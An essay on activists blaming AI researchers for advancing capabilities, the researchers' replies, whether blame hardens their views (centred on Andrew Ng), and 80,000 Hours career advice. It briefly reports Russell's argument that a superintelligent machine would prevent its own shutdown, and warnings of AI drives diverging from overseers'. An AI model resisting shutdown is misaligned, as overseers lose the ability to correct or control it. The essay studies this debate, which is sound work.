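# Blaming researchers for advancing AI capabilities, and how they responded

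## The accusation, the possible replies and what hardening would mean

Some people who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity tell AI researchers that their work makes this more likely, and that they should turn down or leave such jobs. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, reported an extreme case in 2023. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), Ngo wrote that machine learning researchers who find their way into AI safety circles are told there that they are "worse than Hitler", as had happened to a friend. Ngo used this example to warn that campaigning for a pause in AI development could alienate the most competent people in the field.

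Others go further and say that blame changes what researchers believe about the danger. This would be hardening, in which a person rejects the arguments about risk more firmly because someone blamed them. Anecdotes can't show whether this happens, since people doubt the risk for many reasons unrelated to being blamed.

### Why some people think the work is dangerous

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, as opposed to work meant to make them safe. The disputes mostly concern frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. The accusers worry about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction. Some also fear a permanent loss of human control, which people might survive.

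In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that the companies are trying to build systems that improve themselves, and that if they succeed, progress may go from fast to uncontrollable. The resulting systems could be smarter than any human and have drives that diverge from those of the people overseeing them. Benton also writes that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly complained to diplomats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution and keep racing to make the products more powerful.

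The argument that one more capabilities researcher matters also depends on time. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. In *Anonymous advice*, a collection of answers published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, an anonymous expert imagines an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area) and 10 years with an AGI to study. If humanity lasts only 5 years after the first AGI before someone destroys everything, that is enough time to solve half the problem. The other half would need 10 years of work before AGI arrives, and any advance that brings AGI closer reduces the time available for that work.

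Ngo disputed the premise that alignment is the harder of the two problems, arguing that nobody knows this and that great scientists have been wrong before about which technical problems would prove hard. A commenter in the same thread replied that certainty isn't needed, because solving alignment too early does no damage, while reaching powerful AI before solving it might. Even someone undecided about the difficulty therefore has a reason not to hurry. This is a good answer if alignment research can get far without more capable models to experiment on. Ngo doubts that it can, and compared the attempt to asking medieval theologians for the correct theory of physics. Much of the disagreement about capabilities work is about this question, and people who take extinction seriously disagree on the answer.

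### Four strengths of accusation

The accusation, stated or implied, is that a person does wrong by working on AI capabilities or for a frontier company. It varies widely in strength, and accounts of angry researchers often leave out which version the researchers heard.

The mildest form of the accusation is that a researcher's work raises the risk. The expert with the 20-year problem wrote that the first-order effect of capabilities work is "to hasten the destruction of everything". The language is apocalyptic, but it isn't a judgment of anyone's character, and a researcher could agree with the claim and still think the job worth doing.

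*You should not take the job* requires more. The speaker has to believe the job is net harmful, meaning it does more expected harm than good, counting all its effects and considering who would otherwise do the work. Bengio (2026), in an open letter headed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged researchers to leave while stating that the purpose was not "to pass judgement" on those who stay. So this advice can be given without blame, at least on paper, though readers may still feel blamed.

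*You are negligent* adds that the person knew of the danger, or ought to have known, and carried on without enough care. Another of the experts in 80,000 Hours used the phrase "extremely irresponsible" for people who speed up AI because they think alignment is an engineering problem best solved with stronger models. The charge often falls on employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprinted Coxon's statement, which includes the sentence "Neither company is acting responsibly." That sentence criticizes former colleagues only by implication, though Coxon goes on to ask them whether they should keep their heads down.

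The last and harshest accusation is *you are a bad person*. Miller, in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, called for treating those who work on AGI as "reckless and evil and wrong" and for ostracising them. One person who replied to Miller was happy to tell a researcher "The work you're doing is evil" but rejected calling the researcher evil, arguing that judging the whole person cuts off communication and makes gradual changes of mind harder. "Worse than Hitler" also condemns the person rather than the work. Evidence that such insults harden people would not show that Bengio's letter does.

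### Seven replies

Researchers who face some version of the accusation, or who raise it against themselves, have a limited stock of answers.

- The risk is not real. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of machine learning, called the concerns "preposterous", as TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* reported.
- My work does not add to it, or adds next to nothing. An expert in 80,000 Hours counted around 6,000 authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so that one more person is an increase of 1/6,000.
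- Someone else would do it. This is the replaceability argument. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks, told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that without Hinton AI would have come only a week or two later.
- My presence makes things safer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, as possibly the best available way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well.
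- The accuser is the one doing harm. LeCun accused Max Tegmark, who had campaigned for a pause in AI research, of risking "catastrophe" by holding up progress.
- I accept the charge and stay. When Coxon resigned, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.
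- I quit. Coxon did, and so did Benton.

Some of these replies are weaker than they look. The 1/6,000 figure treats all researchers as equal, and a different expert in the same collection objects that the best ones account for large amounts of progress single-handedly. The expert who did the counting argued that the harm is small compared with the good a safety-minded person can do inside the field, which still concedes some harm. A commenter under *Geoff Hinton quits Google* thought Hinton was one of the few people who "definitely does not get to say" that someone else would have done it. Both the estimate of a week or two and the commenter's certainty rest only on judgements about how science would have gone. The replaceability argument is most persuasive when the replacement would be worse, and Benton describes safety researchers at the companies as facing this problem. If they stop, less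 conscientious people take over, but if they carry on, they risk taking part in enormous harm.

People also combine replies. Carlsmith accepts most of what the accusers say about the danger but rejects their view of working at Anthropic. Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building destroys humanity's entire future, and thinks Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. Carlsmith still judges the company net positive in expectation, though without much confidence, and adds that working there could be right even if the company were net negative. Carlsmith also uses a version of the replaceability argument, writing that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the chance that someone else will build it anyway.

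Of the seven replies, only the claim that the risk is not real contradicts the arguments about extinction. Someone who finds those arguments convincing could still give any of the other six. A researcher might detest an accuser, refuse to speak to them again and go back to work. This doesn't count as hardening if the researcher's estimate of the danger stays the same, though it may be a serious loss for the accuser's cause.

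### What would show hardening

A commenter under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* wrote, without citing any cases, that radical talk in AI safety circles repels researchers who do not think of themselves as evil, and that they are then "less inclined to change their point of view" on the risks.

To check whether a researcher's views hardened, someone would need a record of what the researcher thought about the risk before the accusation, preferably written at the time, since people misremember their old opinions. They would also need to know what the accuser said and how strong the charge was. They would then ask the researcher the same questions after the accusation and compare the results with those from similar researchers whom nobody had accused.

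Estimating how much blame hardened researchers' views depends mostly on comparing them with similar researchers whom nobody denounced, a step that is easy to leave out. In an invented example, a group of researchers puts the risk of extinction at 10% on average, and a month after activists denounce them the average is 6%. If the average in the comparison group fell from 10% to 7% in the same month, perhaps because of a reassuring new result, blame explains one point of the four-point drop. The comparison can also reveal hardening when the accused group's answers don't change. If an alarming accident had raised the unaccused group's average to 15% while the accused group stayed at 10%, blame might have kept the accused group's average five points lower than it would otherwise have been.

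The two groups have to be alike at the start, and people who come to discuss extinction differ from AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard University put the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. Researchers who answered a closely related question in a 2023 survey averaged 16.2%, and half of them said 5% or less. The questions were worded slightly differently and two years of AI progress separated them, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. People blamed by activists may instead start out more dismissive than their colleagues, because activists are likely to target prominent people who already play down the risk.

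Psychologists have met these problems in studies of backfire effects, in which a message pushes people the opposite way from the one intended. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an experiment that had found that correcting vaccine myths could backfire. The new version asked its questions before the correction, straight after it and a week later, and included a group that saw no correction. It measured each belief with several questions, because single questions are unreliable and can themselves produce apparent backfire. The effect did not replicate. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study on climate messages, adds another possible explanation, which is that participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Telling people that their career endangers humanity is different from correcting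 vaccine myths or sending climate messages, but these studies are still a reason to distrust a claim of backfire that rests on one person's remark after an argument.

Ngo's anecdote contains only the accusation. Ngo doesn't report what the friend thought of extinction risk before or after the insult.

### Other reasons researchers reject the risk

The simplest rival explanation is sincere disagreement. In remarks quoted in VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*, LeCun said that those who warn of disaster exaggerate the risk and wrongly expect superhuman AI to arrive soon and to resemble current language models. Someone could reach that technical opinion without being accused of anything. If a researcher held it before anyone made an accusation and holds it just as firmly now, there is no change for blame to explain.

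Self-interest can also change a researcher's opinion without an accuser. Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because it is comfortable or convenient, without noticing that this is why, and Bengio has since admitted to it. Money is the obvious motive. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) discloses working at Anthropic and standing to gain from the technology's success, and tells readers to weigh the article's opinions with that in mind. Colleagues may matter as much. A commenter in Ngo's thread recalled warming to advertising after starting work at Google, then slowly returning to the old opinion after leaving. An opinion that shifts with the job, whether or not anyone objects to the job, points to self-interest or the influence of colleagues. To distinguish that from hardening, the comparison would need unaccused researchers with similar employers and pay.

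One expert quoted by 80,000 Hours observed that people at companies doing capabilities work "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. Some of them may have held that view before they joined, which would also fit the word "have".

This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average opinion caused by who joins or leaves. If a company has 100 researchers, 40 of them worried about extinction, and 20 of the worried ones resign, then 20 of the remaining 80 are worried. The worried share has fallen from 40% to 25%, although no one changed their mind. If all 20 move to a second company with the same starting make-up, the share there rises to 60 out of 120, or 50%. A visitor might conclude that working at the first company makes people less worried and working at the second makes them more so. Carlsmith acknowledges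 that safety-minded researchers are gathering at Anthropic in particular. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, found that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, while many at OpenAI had not taken them in. A selection effect could explain at least part of that difference.

Blame might even have driven the 20 out. In that case the accusers would have lowered the share of worried staff at the first company without hardening anyone. A second poll of the company's staff could not distinguish this from people changing their minds. A pollster who tracked down the original 100, wherever they now work, would still find 40 worried people.

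## Andrew Ng and the researchers who rejected the risk

AI researchers were dismissing extinction risk for years before it became common to blame them for adding to it. David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, arrived there as a student in 2013. He had entered the field largely because he worried about extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger (2026) recalls expecting that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or wouldn't have thought about it. He found that most hadn't thought about it and a few were looking forward to it.

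### Mockery, then polite indifference

When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and everyone at the table looked at Krueger as if Krueger were crazy. A longer argument began after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about how machines might far surpass people and then wipe them out. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, said such worries came from reading too much science fiction, and sent the research group's mailing list a radio interview in which he played them down. Krueger wrote back, siding more with the "alarmists". The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent. Almost everyone else Krueger talked to about the danger mocked the idea or called it crazy or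 fear-mongering.

By 2016 people had become more polite. Krueger remembers telling strangers at conferences about trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They said that was cool, then talked about their own work on computer vision. If Krueger asked whether they worried about it themselves, they said not really. Krueger felt like a cult member whom people humour by changing the subject. In testimony to Canada's parliament, Krueger said extinction had been a taboo topic for most of Krueger's career, and that researchers feared discussing it would harm theirs.

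This is one advocate's memory, although Krueger reprints the original email to the group. Some researchers already disagreed with the majority. Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, collected researchers' statements on the subject, including David McAllester's belief that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves. Still, in Krueger's part of the field, the people who raised the danger were the ones who risked their reputations. Blame can't have caused the original dismissal of the risk, though it might have strengthened it later.

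Krueger also thinks researchers engaged with Bostrom's argument only because they felt they needed to defend themselves in public. If so, criticism both annoyed them and got their attention.

### Russell, Etzioni and the first quarrels over motives

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, was one of the few senior researchers warning about the risk in those years. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (Russell, 2019), an article based on a chapter of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, lists arguments from well-known colleagues that Russell thought hardly worth refuting. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. The most common was that we can always switch the machine off. Russell replied that a superintelligent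 machine would anticipate this and take steps to prevent it, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

Yann LeCun made a better argument, writing that AIs will not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them" and that they have no reason to develop an instinct for self-preservation. Russell answered that nobody has to build the instinct in, since staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any objective. This is a technical disagreement about how goal-directed machines would behave.

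Russell did suspect some colleagues of something close to hardening their views. A report from AI100, an organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, claimed that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. Russell knew of no earlier case of serious AI researchers saying this in public, and the report gave no argument for it. He blamed tribalism, an instinct to close ranks against what look like attacks on AI. He was guessing at the writers' motive from the missing argument, and didn't compare the claim with what they had believed before. The supposed attack was also mild by later standards, since it was only the claim that superintelligent AI is possible, which accuses nobody.

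In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show that experts weren't worried by asking fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, by AI Impacts, reports that 80 people answered, a response rate of 41%. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

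Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni's survey hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so his answer was counted as evidence against a danger he was publicly warning about. Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers about the threat directly, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey, because the date a technology arrives is very weak evidence of whether it will be dangerous.

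Etzioni printed an anonymous respondent's remark that Bostrom was "a professional scare monger" and the Donald Trump of AI. BioEdge reproduced the remark in *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. Dafoe and Russell called it an ad hominem attack. Etzioni apologised in print and by email to Bostrom, but still disagreed about the risk. The disagreement was narrower than the insults suggest. Etzioni told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over a period of 50 or 100 years, but that it wasn't urgent.

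A commenter had already accused Etzioni of motivated reasoning in *Etzioni*, a forum thread about his article on why AI will empower people and not exterminate them. The commenter wrote "It must be motivated cognition", refusing to believe that a smart person could otherwise reach his conclusion, but gave no evidence of a bad motive except that Etzioni disagreed. Another commenter pointed out that Etzioni had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994.

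### Ng and the overpopulation of Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford, helped start Google Brain and the online course company Coursera, and by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He is a useful case because he has talked publicly about the danger of AI since at least that year, so his views from before the disputes of 2023 are on record.

In the February 2015 interview *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, Garling asked Andrew Ng whether AI was a threat. Ng replied that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown, because software can become more intelligent without being close to sentience. He said the hype was an unnecessary distraction from technology's effect on jobs, such as those of America's 3.5 million truck drivers.

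A month later, Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quoted the remark that made Ng famous among people worried about AI. He told the interviewer that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might be a serious problem one day, but he saw no realistic path from the software of 2015 to an evil machine, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The danger, in his view, might be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far off for him to know how to work on it productively.

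Russell answered that the right time to start depends on how far away the problem is and how long the solution takes. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Russell also thought the analogy was too favorable to Ng's side, since nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. A better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Dafoe and Russell had also pointed out that the risk doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious or malevolent, so Ng's point about sentience doesn't address the argument he was answering. His point that the problem was far away was more relevant, but it depended on a forecast.

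Ng repeated the Mars line in 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he conceded robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, and that he didn't object to committees studying the question but didn't want to sit on one. In March 2017, six years before the arguments over extinction reached the front pages, he went further and questioned people's motives. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he claimed that people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious issue of job losses.

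### The statement of 2023 and Ng's request for a conversation

In April 2023, Krueger was still asking in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) why many researchers downplayed the danger. The following month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which Krueger says he initiated: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Daily Beast reported in *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on Risk of Extinction* that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three frontier companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't accuse AI researchers of doing wrong.

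Ng responded in June with *Existential Risk?*, one of his letters for the newsletter The Batch. He listed bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentrated power as real problems, but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". Because he respected Bengio and Hinton, he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He promised to speak to people who might explain the danger and to report what he learned, and he asked readers to suggest names.

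In the same letter, Ng made some criticisms of the people giving the warnings, mostly by citing others. He cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who said that a quiet majority of AI researchers don't share the views of a loud AI safety crowd, and the linguist Emily Bender, who said that the warnings distract from present harms. He endorsed the investor Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies have always set off moral panics. He also suggested that focusing on imaginary disasters leaves regulators less time for privacy or antitrust rules, which would be less convenient for technology companies.

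### The students who wanted no part in it

By October Ng had held his conversations. People had told him that AI could help someone build bioweapons, or that AI systems could accidentally drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* he called these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and wrote that they came down to "it could happen". He added that he couldn't prove that AI won't cause extinction, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

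The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, and someone could answer it by describing the steps from present systems to extinction in enough detail to criticise. The comparison with aliens is weaker. People who want to act on a risk need an estimate of how likely it is, not proof from Ng that it won't happen. Companies are also trying to build machines smarter than people, while nobody is trying to attract aliens.

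Ng's reply to the people giving warnings had grown much longer since June. High school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning had said they were apprehensive about AI because it might lead to human extinction, and they didn't want to be part of that. Ng asked whether the warnings were scaring young people away from careers that would be good for them and for society. He granted that many of those who worry are sincere, but accused others of profiting from the warnings, which could help individuals earn speaking fees, nonprofits raise money and legislators collect campaign contributions. He also wrote that lobbyists for some large companies wanted governments to require licences for large models, which would hurt the open-source developers competing with those companies.

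No one had blamed the students, but they had concluded for themselves that they shouldn't work on AI. Ng treats their refusal as fear, but not wanting to be part of something is also a moral position. His evidence is thin, since he doesn't say how many students spoke this way, and Kira Learning is a portfolio company of his own investment firm, AI Fund. Even good numbers wouldn't settle his disagreement with the people he criticises. If the risk is negligible, the warnings have needlessly turned these students away from a good career, but if it is serious, some of them may have made a sensible decision.

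In December 2023, Ng (2023) called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, and accused large companies of hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also put the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century at about one in 10 million, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, or 500,000 times as high, though the question was worded differently.

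Within six months, Ng went from saying he didn't understand the risk to putting it at one in 10 million, which looks like a firmer view. Blame is a poor explanation for the change, because none of these letters mentions anyone accusing him of doing wrong. By his own account, he had asked for the arguments and found them unconvincing, and he had also come to see them as being used to support laws he opposed. He may have been more open in June than he had been for years, or only more polite. He gave no number in 2015 to compare with the one in 10 million, but a danger that might be thousands of years away sounds about as remote.

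### From arguments to motives

Ng's next Halloween letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, was almost entirely about the people who warn of extinction. He wrote little about the risk itself beyond saying that their scenarios were based "less on science than science fiction". He then listed what they stood to gain. Companies could burden their competitors with regulation, and entrepreneurs could impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Others could present themselves as saviours, or sell services that help companies comply with new rules. He also described how a person might gradually become more alarmist. Someone makes a mild statement about danger, receives attention and praise, makes a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent with it.

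That last mechanism applies to Ng as well. By October 2024 he had been publicly calling the fears overblown for more than nine years, to audiences who liked hearing it. He didn't apply the mechanism to himself, though he did declare that he strongly favoured open source and the AI community. He also conceded that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

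In February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris, Ng wrote *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, which argued that "AI safety" was the wrong term for the problem of harmful applications and that people should talk about responsible AI instead. In March 2026, he wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that an "anti-AI coalition" was testing messages on the public to find the ones that turn people against the technology. He cited a large British study in which the extinction message had mostly failed, and wrote that "our community beat it back". He made an exception for people who sincerely feared extinction, saying he respected their intellectual honesty even though he deeply disagreed with them.

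Coxon's resignation post appeared in September 2026 and, according to Constantin, reached 150 million views. Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them, as it had earlier in the boom, to gain publicity and influence regulation. Constantin's publication had looked into the wave of resignation posts and found people imitating one another, with no sign of coordination. Constantin judged that Ng's wording about the risk had barely changed in three years.

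In February 2015, Ng dismissed the risk and complained mildly that the hype distracted people from the issue of jobs. In 2017 he accused people of using the hype to hide something, and in 2023 and 2024 he gave long lists of who profits. Over that time he said more and more about the accusers, while his verdict on the risk changed much less.

Ng may have hardened against the warnings even though his verdict stayed the same. In 2015 he argued that software had no path to anything dangerous and that human-level AI needed very different algorithms. AI has improved enormously since, and Bengio and Hinton changed their minds while watching the same progress. Ng's estimate of the risk might have risen too if he hadn't come to see the people giving the warnings as opponents. It may also have stayed the same because he still finds the arguments vague, or because he invests in AI companies. His letters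 aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

His statements about jobs suggest a broader change. In 2015 he told people that job losses were the problem to worry about, and in June 2023 he was still more worried about them than Andreessen was. But in May 2026 he wrote in The Batch's *Seedance Makes a Splash, Nvidia's AI-Guided Designs, Robots Learn to Forge* that "There will be no AI jobpocalypse" and called the story of mass unemployment a source of unnecessary fear. This is only a partial reversal, because mass unemployment is a more extreme prediction than his earlier worry about truck drivers. Still, he seems to have become more impatient with alarm about AI in general, including alarm about jobs, which leads few people to call researchers evil.

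### Other objections to the extinction statement

Some critics of the 2023 statement accepted that the risk might be real. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the statement was released. They allowed that the year's advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but denied that preventing this was therefore a global priority. They argued that people using AI recklessly or maliciously would do damage much sooner, and that existing systems were already causing harm and would worsen inequality. They also feared that the industry leaders who had signed the statement would use the resulting regulation to cement their power.

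Lazar and colleagues then argued that if the industry leaders who signed the statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. The harshest accusers of the frontier companies demand much the same, although Lazar and colleagues were arguing that extinction was getting too much attention.

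Three researchers affiliated with Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Krueger also works, made a related case. Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie had co-written an article against the open letters of 2023, and in September they explained their position to an interviewer from the AI safety side. They supported research on extinction risk but objected to making it a priority for every government. Richards expected politicians to remember only a few points from any briefing, so he thought that including extinction would displace something like a warning against using biased models in mortgage decisions. He would have supported a statement that researchers need to consider the possibility of extinction.

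They did complain about how advocates argue. Lajoie found that when he explained why he thought extinction unlikely, people tended to bring up other serious harms and imply that he was denying those too. Richards disliked probabilities that seemed to have no basis, and compared them to a poll of palaeontologists on the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur. Neither complaint is about being called a bad person. Richards also volunteered what would change his mind, which someone hardened by blame would be less likely to do. He thought the evidence on AI resembled climate science in the 1970s, and said he would make AI safety a priority if it came to resemble climate science around 2000.

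### Does a career in AI explain the dismissals?

Many advocates explain these dismissals more simply, as motivated reasoning: people whose income, status and life's work depend on AI have an incentive to conclude that it is safe. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Thomas Midgley, an engineer who poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. It describes this kind of self-delusion as a perfectly normal way for scientists to end up doing something self-destructive. It also notes that this explanation doesn't fit everyone, since many heads of AI companies openly acknowledge the danger.

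Motives like these are a good reason to give less weight to a researcher's reassurance, but they aren't evidence that the danger is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that researchers with careers at stake would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing one of them call it safe should lower the estimate only slightly, to about 9%, and the researcher's motive gives no reason to raise it above 10%.

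That calculation applies only to taking a researcher's word. Ng, LeCun and Richards also gave reasons, which anyone can check without knowing who pays them. Russell's asteroid comparison weakens the Mars analogy whether or not Ng had a financial interest in making it. The charge of self-interest is also too easy to return. Ng listed what doomsayers gain from their warnings, just as the advocates listed what researchers gain from dismissing the risk, and his list doesn't help settle whether AI could cause extinction.

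The charge also doesn't fit all of the critics equally well. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Arvind Narayanan studies AI's effects on society. Neither depends on AI companies being left alone the way Ng's investment firm does, and in 2023 both wanted more regulation of the AI systems already in use.

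## Advice against jobs that advance AI capabilities

The students in Ng's letter did not want to be involved in AI because they feared extinction. Other people with the same fear wanted to help prevent it, and had to decide whether to learn the work at the companies they were worried about. Many turned to 80,000 Hours for guidance. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, co-founder Ben Todd explains that 80,000 Hours grew out of a 2010 careers talk at Oxford and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life.

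By mid-2023, 80,000 Hours had asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce the danger from AI should take a job that also makes AI more capable. Eleven answered, on condition of anonymity. The staff had chosen people who disagreed, so a tally of their answers would be weak evidence of what experts in general think.

None of the 11 disputed that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they were advising readers who already feared one. Someone like Ng or LeCun would have heard this advice second-hand, if at all. The advice is therefore a poor test of whether blame hardens dismissive views, since few of its readers held such views.

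### From refusal to "go for it"

The web page identifies the experts only by number. Expert 3 offered a rule of thumb, "don't advance capabilities", and told anyone who had to break it to work in private. They feared that if several teams each trusted themselves with dangerous systems, the most overoptimistic team would destroy everyone. Taking a job that advances capabilities also weakens the example conscientious people could set by refusing together.

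Expert 5 was harsher, arguing that because nobody had a plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, it was unacceptable to publish advances, release models openly or even make AI companies look like a good investment. Expert 5 also warned readers not to fall for "paper-thin excuses" about how a job might one day help alignment. Expert 5 still found it acceptable to work at an AI company that kept its research secret and stayed behind the frontier.

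Expert 10 thought effective altruists "overfocus on the badness of speeding capabilities". Expert 10 agreed that speeding them up is bad, but said that one engineer usually makes little difference and that better safety research or a more influential career can easily outweigh the harm. Expert 1 wished the companies would slow down, but still told people early in their careers that they "should probably go for it" if they could get in and liked the work. Expert 4 listed six considerations for and against taking such jobs, judged them similar in size, and concluded that nobody should be confident.

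### What one person's work adds

These experts share most of their premises but disagree about quantities, such as how much one person speeds up progress. If adding one researcher to the 6,000 whom Expert 8 counted at NeurIPS speeds up the field in proportion, AI gains about an hour and a half of progress a year. But most conference authors don't work at the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told 80,000 Hours' podcast in 2024 that only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people directly advance the most dangerous capabilities. With 1,000 people, the same calculation gives almost nine hours a year, or more than three and a half days for someone ten times as productive as the average. Real research doesn't divide this neatly, but the estimate depends heavily on which researchers are counted.

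Expert 6 thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project was harmful, and asked instead whether the work removes a bottleneck on the way to AGI. The main examples of work that does were better architectures, training methods and hardware for large models that understand the world. Most academic machine learning doesn't remove such a bottleneck, and Expert 6 told students "don't sweat it". The indirect effects are harder to estimate. An impressive result may attract more money and competitors. But spending more on large models now leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending when AGI is close, which could give people longer to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

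80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review that the staff rewrote in August 2024, also ranks building ever larger models as the work most likely to hasten dangerous AI, and fine-tuning and other work after the main training run as less likely to do so. This ranking soon became outdated, because a month after the rewrite OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning after the main training run.

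Whether a company publishes its advances also matters, because other companies can build on what they read. Expert 5 said, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Expert 3 agreed about secrecy but doubted that companies would keep their promises, and expected them to publish enough clues for competitors to follow and go quiet only when it was too late. Expert 11 thought employees could also withhold things from their employer, such as an insight that would bring AGI six months closer.

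80,000 Hours considers the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the job anyway, weak. A company that offers someone a job presumably thinks that person will do it better than the runner-up, so if the job is harmful, that person would do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably increases the total amount of work done. The review adds that, regardless of these effects, doing harmful work yourself is wrong by common-sense morality, even if someone else would do it.

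The value of taking a capabilities job in order to learn depends on what the person does later. Expert 1 thought that the skills a junior employee gains would probably outweigh the harm, even on fairly pessimistic views of capabilities work. Expert 1 made an exception for senior jobs such as fundraising, which help the company a great deal and teach little that is useful for safety. A later Effective Altruism Forum post addressed to software engineers objects that frontier companies have become so selective that anyone they hire as a machine learning researcher could probably already do good research elsewhere, which would make Expert 1's argument strongest for people who can't get the job.

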